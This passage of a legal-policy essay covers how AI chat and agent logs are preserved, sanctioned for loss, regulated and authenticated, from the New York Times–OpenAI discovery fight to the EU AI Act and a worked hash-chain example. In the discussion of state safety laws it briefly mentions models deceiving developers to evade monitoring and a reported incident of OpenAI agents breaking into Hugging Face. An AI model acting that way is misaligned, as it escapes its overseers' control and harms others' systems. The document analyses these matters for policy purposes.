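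By then, OpenAI had delivered the sample, but only after running an AI redaction tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January 2026, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about twenty months after the first request. In March, Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

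According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. The publishers' main body of evidence therefore lacks the kinds of conversation that prompted the preservation order.

The publishers say OpenAI told them in 2025 that it had no document explaining what all the fields in the surviving conversation logs mean. Engineers who work with a system every day can often manage without such a document, but an outside expert may struggle, especially with an agent's log, which is likely to have many more fields than a chat log.

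### The request to punish OpenAI

The publishers were already asking for sanctions in January 2026, as Lidgett (2026) reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. Wang put off a decision in March, and on 9 July the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), submitted another, much longer motion. They allege that OpenAI moved tens of billions of consumer chats into compressed storage that nobody could search, destroyed virtually all its API logs, and kept deleting after the order of 13 May.

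Some of the alleged deletions affected the sample. According to the motion, more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations disappeared before OpenAI produced them, and OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, these make up about 9% of the sample, though the figure in the motion is 10%. The publishers' expert thinks the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. Such fetches are the closest thing in this case to an agent's tool calls.

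To prove intent, the publishers rely on OpenAI's statements about its ability to search its logs. In 2025, OpenAI told the court that it could not search a large set of logs for particular content and that building a tool to do so would be slow and expensive. The publishers say a witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had already run such searches and held a separate set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. They argue that OpenAI could have searched each month's logs for news content before deleting them. Much of the testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot judge how damaging the admissions were.

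OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A sworn declaration in 2025 stated that the company had not deleted data in response to events in the lawsuit. In August 2026, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The case was still pending in late November, apparently without a ruling on the sanctions motion.

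If the court grants the motion, OpenAI will not be able to rely on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. The court will also treat as established, and tell the jury, that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial reproduction of the publishers' work, which would come close to deciding part of the case in the publishers' favor.

The publishers base these requests first on Rule 37(b), which lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, and also on Rule 37(e). They cite *In re Keurig Green Mountain*, a 2022 decision from the same court, under which ordinary negligence is enough for sanctions under Rule 37(b). If Wang accepts the argument, the order of 13 May stopped the deletions and also exposed OpenAI to severe penalties for careless losses after that date, which Rule 37(e) alone does not allow. The publishers also invoke the court's inherent powers, but that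 argument looks weaker because the committee that drafted Rule 37(e) meant to stop courts from using those powers to punish the loss of electronic records.

### The newspaper's own lost logs

OpenAI made its own spoliation complaint, alleging that the Times had lost about five months of logs, from November 2023 to March 2024. The logs were from ChatExplorer, an internal tool the Times had built for its staff to use OpenAI's models. The Times had opened it to employees generally two weeks before it sued. OpenAI wanted every prompt and answer, and asked to question a witness about the alleged loss.

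The loss was an ordinary mistake. The Times's in-house lawyers had ordered a hold on the logs, but the employee who was supposed to carry it out believed the logs already had a one-year retention policy, when the system deleted them after 90 days. After discovering the error, the Times moved the logs to storage with a 360-day limit and began writing a second copy to an archive that keeps data for ten years.

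In *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, Wang (2025) denied both of OpenAI's requests on 19 September. The fair use defence depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles, so the logs of how the newspaper's staff used OpenAI's models were irrelevant. Rule 37(e) therefore did not apply to their "inadvertent loss", and Wang did not have to decide whether the Times had taken reasonable steps to preserve them. OpenAI still says on its web page about the lawsuit that the Times "secretly deleted evidence".

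Wang added that producing the surviving logs would have been disproportionate even if they had been relevant. They would have fit in a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes, but lawyers would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material. At a minute each, that comes to 1,333 hours, or about $1 million at $750 an hour, far more than storing the logs would have cost.

Wang also cited *Keurig* for a demanding test, which requires a party alleging spoliation to show that the lost information would have supported its case. The publishers' sanctions motion relies on a more lenient 2019 decision from the same court, *Karsch v. Blink Health*, which requires only that the remaining evidence plausibly suggest the lost material could have helped. The choice of test matters a great deal when the claimant has never seen the missing transcript.

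The transcript of the harmful run would almost certainly be relevant in an agent case, so the ChatExplorer ruling would be more useful to an operator resisting demands for the agent's other runs. Suppose the salmon wholesaler wanted a year of the freight agent's bookings for other customers, to show that the agent often dropped temperature limits. The broker could object that those records were irrelevant and expensive to review, and the wholesaler would have to explain how they were relevant to its own booking.

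### Google's 24-hour chats

The closest precedent for leaving a short retention period in place concerns messages between people. Google's internal chat service deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. In August 2020, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. Google told employees under the litigation hold to keep relevant chats, but left them to turn the history on themselves. It could have turned it on centrally for all of them, but didn't until early 2023.

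In *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023), Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve employees' chats and had intended to keep them out of the lawsuit. The evidence included messages in which employees asked colleagues to turn chat history off before discussing something sensitive. Donato declined to decide the case on that ground but ordered Google to pay the other side's legal fees for the dispute over the chats. In December 2023, he also told jurors that they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for the plaintiff, Epic Games, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

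Two other federal judges considered Google's chat deletions and imposed no sanctions. In August 2024, Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but declined to sanction it for the deleted chats because sanctions would not have changed the outcome. He warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and preserve evidence does so at its own peril. In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema found Google liable over its advertising technology. She wrote that Google's disregard of its duty to keep evidence might well deserve sanctions, but saw no need for an adverse inference because the trial evidence already proved the case.

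Judges Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts without a jury and had plenty of other documents. An adverse inference matters most when little other evidence survives. That may well be the case after an agent's mistake, because an agent may leave only its log, without the emails and memos that a company's employees write about their plans.

An operator that expects a lawsuit, knows that its agent's transcripts are deleted after 30 days and does nothing has behaved much as Google did, but its intent may be harder to prove. Donato could read what Google's staff had written about the switch. A claimant would have much less evidence if a vendor had set the deletion period years earlier and nobody at the operator had ever discussed it.

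### How often courts impose sanctions

Prominent rulings like these are a poor guide to how often courts penalize parties for losing evidence. The best count of how often parties request such penalties comes from a 2011 study by Emery Lee for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts. Lee searched the dockets of 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008 and found motions for spoliation sanctions in 209 of them, or 0.15%. About half of those motions concerned electronic records.

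Success rates look much higher in *Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations: By the Numbers* (2010). For that paper, the lawyers Dan Willoughby, Rose Hunter Jones and Gregory Antine collected written federal opinions issued before 2010. They found 401 cases in which a party sought sanctions over electronic evidence, and judges awarded sanctions in 230 of them, or 57%.

The count by Willoughby and colleagues does not show that a claimant whose opponent loses a log has a better than even chance of a remedy. It covers only disputes that ended in a written opinion, and judges are probably more likely to write one when the misconduct is serious. It also includes failures other than lost evidence, such as handing documents over late. The Federal Judicial Center's count has the opposite problem, because it misses cases that settled after one side only threatened to file a motion.

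Both studies also predate the 2015 version of Rule 37(e), so they cannot show how often courts impose sanctions now. But the docket count suggests that few operators will face a spoliation motion, which weakens any deterrent effect the rule might have on companies' choice of retention settings.

### Agents that act

No court seems to have ruled yet on the logs of an agent that took actions. Kilpatrick's July 2026 survey of decisions includes only disputes over prompts and chat logs. According to Kilpatrick, judges have applied the ordinary rules for electronic evidence in these disputes rather than a special standard. An agent's transcript is also electronically stored information, so the same rules should be the starting point.

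Several of the rulings in the survey would matter as soon as an operator began investigating. After the copper tubing order, the vendor's engineers would probably rerun the agent with the same email to see what it did. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court strongly protected prompts that lawyers had written to test their legal theories. But in October 2025, the New York court refused to protect a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts and answers, supposedly made at the direction of in-house lawyers, because it contained no legal advice. The manufacturer could therefore obtain the engineers' tests if they looked like routine debugging.

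A party can also lose the protection by using such tests in court. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), music publishers investigated Anthropic's models after suing and planned to have the investigators testify. The court held that the publishers had given up protection for the prompts and outputs of that investigation, but did not make them produce prompts and outputs from before the suit. A vendor that reran its agent privately and then told a jury that the agent behaved perfectly would face the same argument.

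The larger uncertainty is how far the OpenAI orders would apply to a single harmful run. The arguments over those orders depended on sampling. Wang wanted to protect the makeup of a collection of billions of chats, and OpenAI could reply that the surviving chats were a good enough sample. Neither argument makes sense for one run. If the transcript of the tubing order is gone, 20 million transcripts of other orders will not show whether the agent saw the notice clause. The loss may be impossible to repair, which strengthens the case for an early order to save that transcript. The burden of saving it would also be trivial next to OpenAI's.

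The orders were also addressed to a developer that was a defendant, whereas someone harmed by an agent will more often sue the operator. According to the publishers, OpenAI has told the court that it does not have possession, custody or control of its Enterprise customers' logs. If judges accept that position, a claimant would have to get such logs from the business that used the agent, and an order against the developer might achieve little.

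Another question is what counts as the log. OpenAI responded to the order of 13 May by keeping text prompts and outputs. A similar file for the freight broker's agent would probably show whether the wholesaler typed 2°C and whether the model passed the figure on. It would not show whether the broker's software then left the temperature off the booking form.

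## What statutes and regulators already require to be recorded

The freight broker never kept transcripts, so it had nothing to preserve, and only a law requiring it to keep a log could have helped the wholesaler. The EU has passed such a law for some AI systems but has postponed its logging rules until at least December 2027. In the United States, three states require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. In late 2026, federal prosecutors and bank examiners also received guidance on what to ask companies about their use of AI.

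### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every AI system classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, including risks from a substantial change to the system. They must also support the monitoring that the supplier and the operator must each carry out once the system is in use.

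The Act calls the operator the "deployer" and the supplier the "provider", meaning the business that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If these rules covered the copper tubing agent, the vendor that rents it out would be the provider, and the model's developer would be supplying a component. It makes sense to give the vendor the logging duty because its scaffold handles the tool calls.

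Article 12 is vague about what counts as an event. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning. The vendor of a hiring agent could argue that a list of times and final scores is enough, though it would not show what the agent had read in an application. Technical standards may settle the point, but they were not ready in time. According to the law firm Cooley, that delay was the main reason for postponing the rules.

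Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs "under their control" for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute's guide to the Act explains.

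Six months is far longer than developers' usual retention period of 30 days. The word "control" raises much the same problem here as in American discovery. An operator whose agent writes its logs to the vendor's servers may control none of them, in which case the vendor must keep them. Some material may exist only on the model developer's servers, and if the developer did not market the agent, neither retention rule clearly covers that copy. The vendor can avoid this gap by having the scaffold save everything it sends and receives.

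### Which agents are high-risk

Most ordinary business agents, such as those that buy copper tubing or book trucks, fall outside these rules. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. According to Cooley, the main areas are employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

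An agent's classification does not depend on its independence or the money it controls. A purchasing agent that can spend $500,000 without a person's approval is not high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants generally is, even if it cannot spend anything. Systems in the listed areas are exempt if they perform only a narrow procedural task, which might cover an agent that converts CVs to a standard format. A provider relying on this exemption must still register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

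In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging and retention rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Cooley explains that a provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Vendors of agents change their products often, so few are likely to rely on this exemption for long. But they may well argue over whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

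Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty could produce useful records when the model itself is at fault, but it does not require operators to log anything.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for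 a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first, provided a full one follows.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence after an incident.

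A hypothetical staffing agency in Lyon rents an AI agent in January 2028 to screen applications for warehouse jobs. On 10 January the agent rejects a 58-year-old applicant. In May the agency notices that nobody over 50 has reached an interview all year. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, so this is plausibly a serious incident. The agency must inform the vendor first, then the authorities. If it cannot reach the vendor, it must take over the vendor's reporting duties.

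The vendor's engineers suspect a line in the system prompt that favours "recent graduates". They want to delete it and run the same applications again. Article 73 requires the vendor to tell the authorities first, but does not require their permission or a copy of the old prompt. It is unclear whether the rule covers an engineer who deletes the line only to stop the discrimination, because that looks more like corrective action than investigation. The rule appears broader in the Commission's draft guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the provider may not alter the system during the investigation without informing the authorities if the change could affect later analysis.

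The prohibition applies only to the provider. It does not stop the staffing agency from rewriting its own instructions to the agent, or the model's developer from withdrawing the version that made the decisions.

Article 73 does not lengthen the retention period. The log of the January rejection reaches the six-month minimum on 10 July. If the rejected applicant first complains in September, the agency may have already deleted the log lawfully, unless a court decides that a hiring system's purpose called for a longer period or another law required one. An agency that knew of the discrimination in May would be unwise to delete the log, but any duty to keep it would have to come from outside Article 73.

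Article 73, the EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Act's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delay the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging rules and the definition of a high-risk system. Until those sections take effect, Article 73 seems to have very little to apply to.

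### Three state laws about developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing their safety standards. A manufacturer that rents an AI purchasing agent has no duties under these laws, and neither does the agent's vendor unless it is a frontier developer.

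The lawyer LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three laws require reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. California's law largely supports this. A report under it must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer has 15 days to file the report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not mention transcripts, logs or the version of the model involved.

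SB 53 contains one retention rule. If a developer redacts part of a safety document before publishing it, for instance to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer could report a critical incident and delete the transcript the next day without violating SB 53, though this might violate other legal duties, such as those under the federal obstruction statute or the duty to preserve evidence for an expected lawsuit.

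Illinois comes closer to filling the gap because it also requires an annual independent audit, which gives developers a reason to keep the documents auditors need. But an annual audit does little to preserve transcripts that are deleted after 30 days.

The laws also cover very few incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three of these require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

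Arnold and Llerena doubt that this definition covers even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. They object that a developer may need a good deal of information to decide whether an incident is reportable, even though reports are meant to produce that information.

The problem is worse when logs are missing. Investigators would usually want the transcript and the chain of thought to tell whether a model deceived its developer. A developer that had kept neither might honestly conclude that it had no evidence of deception and so nothing to report. The definition therefore gives a developer a small advantage for keeping poor records, much as the law of spoliation does for an operator that never logs.

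Authorities may learn little even from an incident that must be reported. Arnold and Llerena describe the required contents of a report as little more than a date and a brief summary. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, they write, such a report would leave open what prompts and incentives the models had, how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the developer took to notice, and whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before. Investigators could answer the first two questions from prompts and configuration files, and the others from monitoring logs and old incident files, if somebody kept these records.

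They propose requiring reports of more kinds of incident, including some that cause no harm, and giving agencies the power to decide what reports must contain and to investigate. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a short notice first and a full account later. This would burden the developer less than having to report everything at once, but a full account written months later would depend on records saved at the start. The duty to preserve records would therefore have to begin with the first notice.

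### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report certain incidents within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model.

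The bill as introduced adds little to the state laws' requirements on evidence. A report would have to state the date, why the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. The Commerce Department could require more by regulation, but would not have to. The bill gives the officials who receive reports no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas, so they would depend on what the developer volunteered.

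The largest developers, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. That body might see logs that a government office never would, and it would have to refer a suspected imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law, and a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Like those state laws, the bill covers developers, so it would not require the operator of an ordinary business agent to keep a log.

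### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes, the internal systems companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking. The guidance covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, so it applies to operators as well as developers. The department calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but the term includes the ordinary AI tools that an existing statutory definition covers.

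Under the DOJ memorandum described in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions and warnings. They should also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

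The memorandum gives zero data retention, in which the developer stores nothing, as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should consider whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company can therefore defend the arrangement more easily if it keeps its own logs.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). It still matters because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms to settle.

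Suppose a chain of physiotherapy clinics uses an agent to turn therapists' notes into Medicare bills, and for six months the agent has billed 30-minute sessions as 45-minute ones. If the agent misread the notes and nobody noticed, the clinics have probably overcharged without committing fraud. If a manager told the agent to round every session up, or saw warnings and ignored them, the case is much more serious. The agent's transcripts might show which happened.

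If the clinics kept no transcripts, prosecutors, who bear the burden of proof, would struggle to prove what the manager intended, and the memorandum does not change that. Robinson reports that weak controls do not necessarily establish a guilty state of mind, and that unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself make anyone criminally liable. But prosecutors who had other evidence against the manager, such as emails, could now treat the missing transcripts as a fault in the clinics' compliance programme and be less lenient with the company. Good records could make them more lenient. Smalley quotes the memorandum as allowing credit for a risk-based programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Early detection that leads to a prompt fix and a voluntary report also counts strongly in a company's favour.

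The guidance therefore makes it riskier for an operator to log nothing, at least if its agent does work that could break federal criminal law. It will affect other operators less. The salmon wholesaler could not enforce the memorandum against the freight broker, though a lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful company does. It is unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that choose short retention periods to comply with privacy law.

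### Banks and federal agencies

Some regulators inspect companies without waiting for an accident. In November 2026, the federal regulator of national banks gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including agents. The framework lists documentation and auditability as one of sixteen areas to consider, and groups it with testing, vendor oversight and internal audit as ways to obtain evidence that a bank's controls still work.

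The framework assesses risk mainly by what could go wrong, how much authority the agent has and how closely people supervise it. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The copper tubing agent would deserve close attention under the framework, although it is not on the EU's high-risk list. The framework describes its considerations as illustrative and leaves much to examiners' judgement. A bank that cannot explain an agent's payments may still face difficult questions at its next examination, well before any customer sues.

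The Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to make records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* addresses how far this duty covers AI. Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, but using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. An audit trail (a log of queries and results) is likely to be a record if the agency captures it and uses it for a purpose such as an investigation, but probably not if an employee switches it on only as a personal reminder.

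Material that an AI creates and that is stored only on an outside platform is not necessarily a record until the agency downloads or otherwise captures it. An agency could therefore leave an agent's transcript on a developer's servers and let it expire there. The guidance also lets agencies delete some "intermediary" records once they have created the next version, and "transitory" ones when nobody needs them any longer. An investigator trying to find out how an error got into a final report might need those intermediate steps.

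Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The statute gives this argument some support, because an agency that let an agent refuse permits without recording why would struggle to show that it had adequately documented its decisions. The National Archives' guidance does not directly address that situation. The five common uses of AI it lists all involve a person asking for text, such as an answer, a summary or a first draft, and it leaves room for further guidance as new uses emerge.

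### The tubing order under these rules

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who it covers | What they must record or keep | For how long | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6); from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | No automatic extension |
| EU AI Act, Article 73; applies now, but to few if any systems | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No separate log | No period set | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days; inform authorities before an investigation that alters the system |
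| California, New York and Illinois laws; enacted | Frontier developers | In California, unredacted versions of published safety documents | Five years in California | A brief report |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced; not law | Frontier developers | No incident logs specified | No period set | Report within 72 hours |
| Justice Department memorandum; in use | Companies whose compliance prosecutors evaluate | Nothing compulsory; prosecutors ask for a "reliable account" | No period set | Prosecutors ask whether the company can preserve evidence |
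| Bank examiners' framework; in use | National banks | Documentation that examiners may review | No binding period | Depends on the examiners |
| Federal Records Act; in force | Federal agencies | AI material that meets the definition of a record | Set by approved schedules | No AI-specific rule |

If the manufacturer in the tubing case and its vendor had kept no transcript, they would probably have broken none of these rules. Tax and accounting law would require the manufacturer to keep the invoice, which shows how much copper it bought and at what price, but not whether the agent had read the notice clause in the contract.

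If the vendor rented the same scaffold to the staffing agency in Lyon, it would have to build automatic logging into that product once the postponed rules apply, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It could still leave logging switched off for the customers that buy copper.

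## Chain of custody: showing that a log is genuine and complete

Suppose the vendor in the copper tubing case did log the agent's run and produces the log in court. It shows that the contract search returned clause 19, on delivery times, but not clause 14, on notice of price rises. If the log is accurate, the manufacturer's badly organised contract files caused the mistake. The manufacturer may suspect that someone at the vendor edited the log overnight, that the scaffold recorded the wrong clause, or that the agent ran another search that nobody logged. Forensic procedure and cryptography can do much to establish whether anyone edited the log, but they help much less if it was wrong or incomplete from the start.

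### Copying the log

Two documents describe the usual way to handle digital evidence. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving it. NIST Special Publication 800-86, a US government guide from 2006, also covers examination, analysis and reporting. Their typical case is a disk or phone that an investigator can seize. An agent's log usually sits on a shared cloud server that investigators won't take offline, so they start from an export.

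In the tubing case, the investigator would first list the places that might hold records: the vendor's log store, the price database, the mail host and the developer's servers. The NIST guide recommends ranking sources by their likely value, how quickly they will disappear and how much effort they take to copy. The developer's short-lived copy would come near the top.

An engineer at the vendor then exports the run and records the time, the account used and the exact query. The query matters because a filter set to the wrong time zone could leave out the whole run. The engineer immediately computes a hash of the exported file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file changes. One copy goes into safe storage, and the experts analyse only duplicates of it. Anyone can later check that a duplicate matches the export by computing its hash and comparing the two codes.

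From then on, everyone who handles the file adds to the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Each entry states who handled the file, when and why, and any change they could not avoid making.

This procedure protects the file only after it is exported. If the engineer exported the log at 9:20 the next morning, the custody record does not cover the nine and a half hours after the order, when the log was on the vendor's own servers.

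### Getting the log admitted

Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a log in federal court needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. Testimony from an employee who knows the system is usually enough. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead describe the system and show that it "produces an accurate result".

Since December 2017, a party has been able to use a written certificate instead of calling a witness. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that Rule 902(13) combines the test in Rule 901(b)(9) with the certificates that courts already accepted for business records. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A guide on JD Supra describes Rule 902(14) as a way to avoid paying a forensic expert to testify, provided the copy's hash matches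 the original's. The vendor would want a Rule 902(13) certificate for how the scaffold produced the log and a Rule 902(14) certificate for the exported copy.

According to Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, a 902(13) certificate must set out the signer's qualifications, what the signer would say at trial, and the process that generated the evidence, so a single sentence swearing that the log is genuine is not enough. The party offering the log must give the other side written notice, the evidence and the certificate in advance, which gives the other side time to find its own expert.

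Admission does not establish that the log is accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, notes that an opponent can still object that information certified under Rule 902(13) is unreliable. A transcript also contains statements people wrote, which the hearsay rule may exclude if a party offers them to prove that they are true. The rule probably would not exclude the supplier's email, because a party would offer it to show what the agent read, whether or not the price in it was genuine.

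### Proposed Rule 707

Expert opinions face a stricter test under Rule 702, which requires them to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might avoid this test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert, perhaps through a technician who only ran the program. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

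The committee had voted 8-1 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comments were mixed, and most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, noted that the phrase, taken literally, covers any computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. But the committee proposed the rule because Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies, so the objection is weak in those cases.

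Some commentators wanted to delay the rule until a problem arose. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

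In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "a product of artificial intelligence", meaning a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The party offering the evidence must give notice and show that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Showing this usually requires an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

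The committee then decided not to publish the new version until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any form of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

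Rule 707 would probably not apply to most of an agent's log. An entry showing that the agent ordered 40 tonnes records an event, and no expert opinion would be needed to establish it. The rule would matter if the manufacturer fed the log to another AI model and offered as evidence that model's conclusion that hidden text in the email caused the order. A second model's summary of the agent's reasoning is a harder case, because it is partly a record and partly an interpretation.

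The draft note to Rule 707 would also have judges consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that wants courts to accept its AI tool's conclusions would have a reason to keep logs, a reason the law otherwise seldom provides.

Changing Rule 901(b)(9) could affect ordinary agent logs more. Critics want to abolish the rule because its phrase "accurate result" confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a memo in which the committee's reporter warned that abolition could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

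### A hash chain by hand

A hash chain can reveal edits made before a log is exported, unlike a hash computed at export, because the software computes a code for each entry as it writes the log. Each code is calculated from the entry and the previous code. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler calculation. The chain starts from 000. For each entry, the software multiplies the previous code by 7, adds a number taken from the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

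Suppose the search returned clause 14 and the scaffold logged it correctly. The last column shows the codes that result if somebody changes 14 to 19 and recalculates everything after it.

| Entry | Number used | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read email with new price of $11.20 | 1120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Contract search returned clause 14 | 14 (changed to 19) | 854 | 859 |
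| 3. Set price in database to $11.20 | 1120 | 098 | 133 |
| 4. Ordered 40 tonnes | 40 | 726 | 971 |

The original code for entry 2 is 7 × 120 + 14 = 854. For entry 3, 7 × 854 + 1,120 = 7,098, so the code is the last three digits, 098.

If an engineer at the vendor changes only the clause number, anyone who repeats the sum gets 859, but the log still has 854. If the engineer corrects that code to 859, entry 3 no longer matches, because its code should then be 133 and the log has 098. To hide the edit, the engineer has to recalculate every code from there to the end of the log. All the sums then agree, but the log ends in 971 instead of 726, and only someone who kept the original 726 can notice the change.

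The toy example has only a thousand possible codes, so clause 1014 would give the same code as clause 14. SHA-256 has about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. Real systems also fix the format of each entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for checking what an agent may do. The system computes each code from the previous code, a sequence number and the entry's fields in a standard layout. Without a standard layout, saving the same fields in a different order would change the code and look like tampering.

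### What passes the check

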